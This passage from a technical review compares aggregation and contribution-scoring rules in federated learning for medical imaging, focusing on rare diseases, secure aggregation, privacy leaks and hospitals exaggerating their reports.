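Here $\eta_s$ is the server's step size, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old changes fade, and $\tau$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the average change is 0.1 for one parameter and 0.001 for another every round. FedAvg moves the first parameter a hundred times as far. Adam soon moves both by about $\eta_s$ per round, because it divides each change by its usual size. This could help the model recognize a rare cell type if the relevant parameters change only slightly but always in the same direction, but it cannot help if the hospitals' changes cancel out, because there is then no average change to enlarge.

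Adam also enlarges small changes unrelated to rare cells. Ansah and colleagues think that it amplified conflicts between the hospitals in ResNet-34, where FedOpt's balanced accuracy was about 20 points below FedAvg's. Another possible cause is batch normalisation, which ResNet-34 uses and DINOv2 does not. If the server also applied Adam to the means and variances that batch normalisation layers store, steps of equal size could ruin them.

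### Size or equal weights for heart scans

An older study compares the two forms of FedAvg directly. Linardos, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning for multi-center imaging diagnostics*, used heart scans of 180 patients from four centres to distinguish hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, from a normal heart. They simulated the federation on one server. Every centre took seven local steps per round regardless of its size, so differences in step count do not distort the comparison.

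The table gives AUROC for different kinds of altered training images. In one test, every centre contributed patients to both training and testing. In the other, the model diagnosed patients at a centre that had taken no part in training.

| Alterations to training images | Known centres, weights by size | Known centres, equal weights | New centre, weights by size | New centre, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
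| None | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Rotation and flipping | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Also shape | 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.737 |
| Also shape and intensity | 0.839 | 0.842 | 0.731 | 0.768 |

Neither rule is consistently better. At known centres, equal weights lowered the score of the largest centre, Sagrada Familia, in all four comparisons and raised the score of the smallest, Sant Pau, in three. This is to be expected, since equal weighting raises Sant Pau's weight from 13% to 25%. At new centres, the better rule depends on the training images, and with so few patients the differences could easily be due to chance.

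The study cannot show which rule is better for rare diseases, because 92 of the 180 patients had the disease, and changing the weights moves its effective share only from 51% to 50%. Linardos and colleagues considered a task with more diagnoses but rejected it because the centres' labels overlapped too little, with one centre having only patients with dilated cardiomyopathy. Rejecting it removed the kind of label skew that makes rare diagnoses difficult.

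### Breast cancers missed at 96% accuracy

Lachemi, Merati and Mahmoudi (2026) kept that difficulty in *Federated Learning for Breast Cancer Classification*. They compared five methods on mammograms, using public collections to simulate five clients on one computer. Besides FedAvg and FedProx, they tested FedNova, which adjusts for unequal numbers of local steps, and FedDyn and SCAFFOLD, which aim to correct local drift. The table gives recall for malignant images, in percent.

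| Data | Malignant images | FedAvg | FedProx | FedNova | FedDyn | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, unequal class mixes | 28.6% | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several sources | 35.3% | 0.9 | 77.3 | 3.0 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| Several sources, severe imbalance | 3.9% | 39.2 | 56.7 | 39.2 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| Same, with distorted images | 3.9% | 0 | 60.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |

In the last row, FedAvg classifies every image as benign and still has an accuracy of 96.1%. FedProx detects 177 of the 293 cancers and has an accuracy of 98.5%.

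Rarity alone does not explain the failures. FedAvg found only 43 of 4,800 cancers when more than a third of the images were malignant but the clients' data came from different sources. Local drift is a likely cause, since each client made 100 passes through its data in every round. With the published batch size and 70% of the images used for training, the largest client in the severely imbalanced data took about 12,000 steps per round and the smallest took about 600. FedProx adds a penalty that limits this drift.

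The comparison between methods is less clear than it appears in the table. The published formula for FedNova weights clients by their number of local steps, whereas the original method normalises their updates. When clients use the same batch size and number of passes over their data, weighting by steps is nearly the same as weighting by dataset size, which would explain why FedNova and FedAvg have identical or nearly identical results in three settings.

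As printed, FedDyn's formula also differs from FedProx's only in the strength of the penalty. Yet FedDyn detects 82.3% of the cancers before the distortions and 2.4% afterwards, while FedProx's detection rate barely changes. If the software follows the printed formulas, the results depend heavily on the penalty strength or on chance, and they do not show whether the original FedDyn would help.

SCAFFOLD's corrections cancel on the server if the global correction is the average of the clients' corrections, which leaves an equally weighted average. In the severely imbalanced data, equal weights would raise the effective share of malignant images from 3.9% to 7.3%, because the largest client has 72% of the images but few cancers. This could explain why SCAFFOLD finds more cancers than FedAvg in that data, although it finds none with distorted images.

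The recalls may also be too high. Lachemi and colleagues describe keeping 20% of the images for testing, but their results cover all 7,560 images in the severely imbalanced data. Most of those images would have been in the training set, so FedProx may be worse at recognising cancers in new images.

### When the smallest hospital has seven cases

In *Collaborative assessment of the risk of postoperative progression*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) used records from four hospitals to predict which lung cancers would return or spread within three years of surgery. About one in six of the 926 patients had this outcome. The team simulated the federation on one PC. Their method, RFed, shares only part of each model, so each hospital keeps its own version, and it uses a loss designed for class imbalance.

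RFed averaged an AUROC of 0.923 across the four hospitals, compared with 0.872 for FedAvg. Its average F1 score was 0.598, higher than FedAvg's 0.569 but lower than the 0.621 of MetaFed, another personalised method. RFed's better ranking of patients therefore did not make it the best at classifying those whose cancer progressed.

The smallest hospital's test set had 45 patients, only seven of whom had progression, so its results can establish little. When Liu and colleagues set the specificity (the share of patients without progression whom the model classifies correctly) to 80%, the model detected six of the seven progressing cancers, or 85.7%. At 90% specificity it detected none. Yet the paper reports an AUROC of 0.970 for this hospital. A model that detects no cases until it has wrongly flagged a tenth of the other patients cannot have an AUROC much above 0.90, so at least one of these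 figures must be wrong.

### Rare syndromes from photographs of faces

A different kind of classifier can handle diseases seen at only one hospital. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (Ünal, Baykara and colleagues, 2025) adapts GestaltMatcher, which compares a patient's face with photographs of people who have known syndromes. All the syndromes are rare in the population, but the study trained on 204 that had at least seven images each and used those with fewer images only for testing.

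Ünal and colleagues simulated the hospitals by dividing the photographs into 4, 8 or 16 groups on one server, and averaged the groups' models with equal weights. They compared near-uniform mixes with a division in which no two of eight groups shared a syndrome. The table gives the percentage of patients whose correct syndrome was the closest match or among the 30 closest.

| | Similar mixes, closest | Similar mixes, top 30 | No shared syndromes, closest | No shared syndromes, top 30 |
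|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training syndromes | 50.2 | 88.0 | 48.1 | 86.2 |
| Syndromes with under seven images | 37.3 | 74.7 | 35.8 | 72.7 |
| Same, compared with all syndromes | 23.6 | 57.6 | 22.6 | 55.4 |

Reducing label coverage to one group per syndrome lowered performance by only one to two points. This is probably because the system compares the photographs' features and does not use the last layer, where local training pushes the vectors of absent syndromes in the wrong direction. The system can also add a syndrome using new reference photographs, without training an output for it.

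Frequent averaging mattered more. The results above come from averaging the models after every pass through the data. When the groups trained for 50 passes and averaged their models only once, the closest match in both divisions was correct for only about 37% of patients whose syndromes were included in training.

Even so, the rarest syndromes remain hard to identify. When the system has to consider all the syndromes, its closest match is wrong for more than three quarters of these patients (last row of the table). Ünal and colleagues report that federation kept at least 90% of the performance of pooled training, and that pooled training also did badly on this task. They do not report how well each group would have done alone, so the benefit of joining the federation is unknown.

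### Brain tumours and live hospital networks

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge has compared aggregation rules under more uniform conditions than most individual papers. Teams train the same network on the same data to outline parts of a brain tumour, but each team chooses how to combine the hospitals' models. The data come from real hospitals, but the training runs on one machine.

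*FedCostWAvg* (2021), the best entry that year, set the weights partly by how much each hospital's loss had fallen. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) compared seven teams from 2022 on data from 23 sites. Six teams combined several measures, such as dataset size, recent improvement and closeness to the average model. Multiplying the measures tended to work better than adding them, but no single rule was clearly best.

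Some of these choices would be risky for rare diseases. Favouring models close to the average could reduce a specialist hospital's weight, as ShapFed can. The top-ranked team in 2022 trained only on the six largest hospitals, which saved time but would exclude a small clinic that had the only cases of a disease.

*The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (Linardos, Pati and colleagues, 2025) compares methods from six teams, using 1,251 training cases and 570 hidden test cases. The top-ranked team based its weighting on PID controllers, which respond to an error's current size, accumulated total and rate of change. Its method also trained fastest, with average Dice scores of 0.73 to 0.76 for the three tumour regions. All the patients had gliomas, so the challenge did not test whether the weights would help a model recognise an uncommon diagnosis.

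*The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wider FeTS initiative also trained a model to outline glioblastomas over a live network of dozens of institutions. Glioblastoma is an uncommon cancer, but the whole project focused on it, so the model did not have to distinguish it from a much more common disease.

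In a separate part of the 2022 challenge, 32 institutions on six continents tested 41 models on their own patients, though the models had been trained on pooled data. The best model usually did well but failed on some patients, both at hospitals that had supplied training data and at new ones. Zenk and colleagues also found serious labelling errors in 125 of the 1,201 test cases they could inspect. With an error rate of about 10%, wrong labels could outnumber the few correct examples of a rare disease, whichever weights the server used.

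The next challenge, FeTS++ 2027, adds a task much closer to the problem of low label coverage. Models must distinguish gliomas from meningiomas, tumours that usually grow from the membranes around the brain. Of the 26 training sites, 16 have only gliomas and two have only meningiomas. The sites have between 4 and 542 cases each, and 19 have fewer than 50. Ten sites have meningiomas and 24 have gliomas, so FedRAW would give a site with only meningiomas 2.4 times the weight of one with only gliomas.

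Tang and colleagues have published the design but no results. The score will be 40% balanced accuracy, 40% another measure that accounts for class imbalance, and 20% training speed. Training will again run in a simulator. Meningiomas are not rare, so the task will test low coverage rather than a shortage of cases. Models may also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the tumour, because at most of these sites the hospital alone is enough to know the diagnosis.

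## What the server must see, and whether it can trust it

In a simulated federation, researchers can calculate any weight, but a real server has only what the hospitals send it. Weighting rules differ greatly in how much information they need.

| The server needs | Weighting rules |
|---|---|
| Only the average of the models | Equal weights |
| One number from each hospital | Weights by size, q-FedAvg, Fed-MAS |
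| The class mix of each hospital | FedRAW |
| The list of findings each hospital annotates | Surgical aggregation |
| Each hospital's own update or model | CGSV, ShapFed, SpectralFed, CELM |
| Each hospital's own update or model, plus results on validation images | FedMS, FedCE |

Validation images are often the hardest to get. In *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025), the server keeps a set of labelled images and tests every returned model on them after each round. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) describes such a validation set as standard in Shapley-based methods. For a rare disease, the set may be too small to be much use. If a model recognises half of all cases, its measured recall on ten images of the disease has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

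### Secure aggregation

Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training images from a hospital's update. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual one. In a common version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose local training changes one parameter by 5 at hospital A, by 2 at B and by −1 at C. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 13, and B and C share 72. A sends 5 + 40 + 13 = 58, B sends 2 − 40 + 72 = 34, and C sends −1 − 13 − 72 = −86. None of these numbers tells the server much, but they add up to 6, the true total. (Real systems do the arithmetic in a way that makes each masked number look completely random.)

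The server can still weight hospitals unequally if each hospital can work out its own weight. When the weight of hospital $k$ is proportional to some number $g_k$, the hospital sends both $g_k w^k$ and $g_k$ in masked form, and the server calculates

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_k g_k w^k}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

Setting $g_k = n_k$ gives weighting by size without revealing any single hospital's image count to the server. The same method works for weights based on losses or on Fed-MAS's rescue factors.

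FedRAW would first need a count of the hospitals that have each diagnosis. Each hospital would contribute a one or a zero, so secure aggregation could compute the total. Bajpai and colleagues assume that hospitals may share their class mixes, and leave computing these counts privately to future work. Asynchronous training makes privacy harder to protect because FedRAW averages again whenever a model arrives, and comparing successive totals could expose what changed.

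ShapFed, SpectralFed and CELM require the server to examine each hospital's model, so they do not fit this scheme. A hospital could do some of the calculations itself. For ShapFed, it could compute its cosines from its own update and the average, then report them. But these methods were attractive partly because they did not depend on what hospitals report.

Secure aggregation also protects a hospital least when no other hospital has cases of the same disease. If only one hospital annotates a finding, surgical aggregation's "average" output for that finding is that hospital's own output.

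### Scoring hospitals without seeing their updates

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, designed two contribution scores that work with secure aggregation. After a round, everyone knows the starting model $w_0$ and the new average $w$. Hospital $k$ also knows $u_k$, the part of the change that came from its own update. It can therefore build two more models, one with only its own part added to the old model and one with its own part removed from the new model. It tests them on labelled images that all the hospitals share, and calculates

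$$\alpha_k = \tfrac12\bigl[\nu(w) - \nu(w-u_k)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\nu(w_0+u_k) - \nu(w_0)\bigr],$$

where $\nu$ again measures how good a model is. The Fair-Private score is $\alpha_k$, rescaled so that all the scores add up to $\nu(w)$. An older score, leave-one-out, uses only the first bracket.

In the Shapley example, hospitals P and Q have only the common disease, R has only the rare one, and $\nu$ is balanced accuracy. Suppose the starting model recognises neither disease and scores zero. Leave-one-out gives P and Q nothing, because either could replace the other, whereas Fair-Private gives P, Q and R their Shapley values of 25, 25 and 50 points.

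Each hospital reports its own Fair-Private score, so it could exaggerate. The second score, Everybody-Else, therefore ignores what a hospital reports about itself. To score hospital $k$, every other hospital measures how much the federation achieves beyond the measuring hospital's own part, and the server adds up these measurements. Hospital $k$ is the only one included in "the rest" every time, because each of the others leaves itself out of its own measurement.

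If every hospital is honest, each score reduces to $\alpha_k$ plus a constant shared by all hospitals. The ranking stays the same, but the shares move much closer together. P, Q and R would get 31%, 31% and 38%. In a federation of six where the $\alpha_k$ add up to the total improvement, a hospital with half the credit under Fair-Private would get only 18%. Using these scores directly as aggregation weights would be close to weighting all hospitals equally. A hospital that contributes nothing would also get a positive score.

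Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on three medical datasets and CIFAR-10, each split among nine clients using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and Shapley values they calculated from the individual updates. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Cosine with the average |
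|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Brain MRI | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Lymph-node tissue (PatchCamelyon) | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

They also calculated true Shapley values by training a separate model for every group of clients. The two new scores correlated with these values at about 0.97 on the brain scans and between 0.83 and 0.87 on the other three datasets. The poor result for cosines is a reason for caution about ShapFed, although this test compared whole models and ShapFed compares last-layer vectors one class at a time.

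The shared test set had the same number of images of every class, so a rare disease counted as much as a common one. Real hospitals would have to find those images, and every hospital would need a copy. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest using synthetic images, but these are hardest to make for the rarest diseases. They found that weighting clients by the new scores gave a better model than equal weights. But the clients in that experiment had similar class mixes and differed in how many of their labels were wrong, so it does not test whether the scores improve results for a rare disease.

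### What a weight can reveal about patients

An aggregation rule that identifies which hospital has a rare disease also reveals something about that hospital's patients. In the CELM paper, Ukaye and colleagues used their probes to estimate the class mixes in Fed-ISIC2019. The error, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, was 0.535 for a uniform guess and 0.265 for CELM's estimates. Anyone who knows dermatology would expect moles to dominate and could easily beat a uniform guess, so an informed outsider would learn less from the probes than these figures suggest. On the most uneven split of CIFAR-10, the divergence fell from 0.646 to 0.145.

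The same leak can occur in methods other than CELM. *Whispers of Data* (2025) shows how to infer a client's class mix from the updates it sends, and *Fed-Listing* (2026) does so from last-layer changes in graph neural networks. Training at a hospital without a disease only ever pushes that disease's vector away from the hospital's images, so any server that sees individual updates could learn roughly which diseases each hospital treats.

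A hospital's count of a common disease may reveal little that it would not publish anyway, but a count of a rare disease can point to a particular person. If the count goes from zero to one in the month that someone is known to have visited the hospital's clinic, the change may reveal that person's diagnosis.

Hospitals could add random noise to their counts, as in differential privacy, to limit how much one patient can change what the server receives. At a typical setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients. That makes no practical difference to the MoleMax archive's count of 3,720 moles, but it is nearly half of the Heine archive's count of three vascular lesions. Enough noise to protect the few patients with a rare disease would also hide much of the information the weight depends on.

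### False reports

When a hospital's reward or influence depends on its own figures, it has a reason to exaggerate them.

Bajpai and colleagues used the handwritten characters to test the effect of a false report. One client that had only common characters claimed that 90% of its images showed a rare one, but it still trained on its real images. FedRAW's accuracy on the rare characters fell from 23.8% to 17.6%, and its overall accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

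Limiting each client's weight to 30% helped only when the final weights stayed within that limit. When the server cut larger weights to 30% and then rescaled all of them, the false client's weight rose back to between 32% and 39%. When the server instead held that client at 30% and divided the excess among the others, accuracy on the rare characters rose to 20.2%, which recovered 42% of the loss. Overall accuracy recovered 84% of its loss.

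The false client still had the largest weight in 54% of the averages. Clients that really had rare characters had the largest weight in 37%, down from 77% before the false report. All these figures come from single runs, and FedRAW's accuracy on rare characters varied by more than six points between runs with apparently identical settings, so the 42% is very uncertain.

A limit on each hospital's weight also affects honest specialists. In the three-hospital example, CELM gave hospital C half of the weight because C had most of the evidence for the rare disease. A 40% limit would reduce C's influence even if C had reported its evidence honestly.

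The server could check each hospital's report against its update, since a hospital with hundreds of cases should send a model that has learned something about them. Bajpai and colleagues suggest a similar check. But it requires the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A federation that wants both privacy and honest reports may therefore need an outside auditor to inspect the hospitals' records.

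Everybody-Else removes a hospital's direct control over its own score, but the hospital can still understate what the others contribute. This lowers their scores and, because the server scales all scores to a fixed total, raises the hospital's own share. In a test on brain scans with six clients, each client's measurements accounted for 13% to 31% of every other client's score.

Inspecting the updates does not guarantee that the server gets trustworthy information either. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that clients could distort contribution scores by altering their updates.

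### Scores that change with the aggregation method

Contribution scores can also shift with the aggregation method, even when every client is honest. In *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) trained federations of three or five clients with eight aggregation methods, in more than 20,000 runs on everyday images. In every round, they used Shapley values to calculate each client's share of the credit. In the most extreme cases, a client's share differed by 50 percentage points between methods. Some differences between FedAvg and the other methods reached 30 points.

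These clients differed mainly in size, so the instability can occur without a rare class. Geimer and colleagues also judged the scores by how closely they matched each client's share of the images, which would be a poor standard for a small specialist hospital.

Pejo and colleagues likewise found that methods for handling differences between clients, such as FedProx and FedNova, can substantially change the scores. A federation with strong label skew is likely to use one of these methods, and that could change which hospitals its weighting rule favours. If it cut hospital C's weight from 50% to 20%, and the other hospitals shared the rest in proportion to their size, the rare disease's effective share would drop from 10.3% to 4.5%.

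One remedy is to average the scores over many runs. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) repeated training 30 times for each federation, choosing one of five aggregation methods at random in every round. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of a client's share was about one percentage point or less across these runs, compared with 5 to 7 points across the eight fixed methods. The averaged scores were also closer to the clients' shares of the images in 85% of the scenarios.

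Thirty training runs take a lot of compute, and even consistent scores can undervalue a rare disease. Image counts avoid this problem because they do not depend on how the server trains the model. An audited count may be a safer basis than a more sophisticated score for a weight meant to protect a rare disease, as long as the count does not expose individual patients.

### Credit for accuracy and credit for fairness

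A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) scored each client separately on how much it improved a model's accuracy, fairness between groups, tolerance of random noise and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. The data were census records, CIFAR-10 images and film reviews, though the film reviews had no fairness score.

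With 20 clients, the rank correlations between the accuracy score and the other scores were all between −0.08 and 0.08. With four clients and unequal data, they ranged from −0.39 to 0.31. So a client that helps accuracy doesn't necessarily help the other qualities, and some clients made them worse. But random error in the scores would also push the correlations towards zero, so the underlying contributions may be more closely related than they appear.

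Fairness here means demographic parity, which requires a model to give a certain label equally often in different groups. It does not measure whether the model recognises rare diseases. It would also be a strange goal for a disease that is more common in one group.

The choice of measure also affects class fairness. Hospital R's share of the credit rose from 1% to 50% when balanced accuracy replaced overall accuracy, and it would be 100% if $\nu$ were recall on the rare disease alone. But a model that labeled every image with the rare disease would also have perfect recall, so the F1 score for that disease would be a safer measure.
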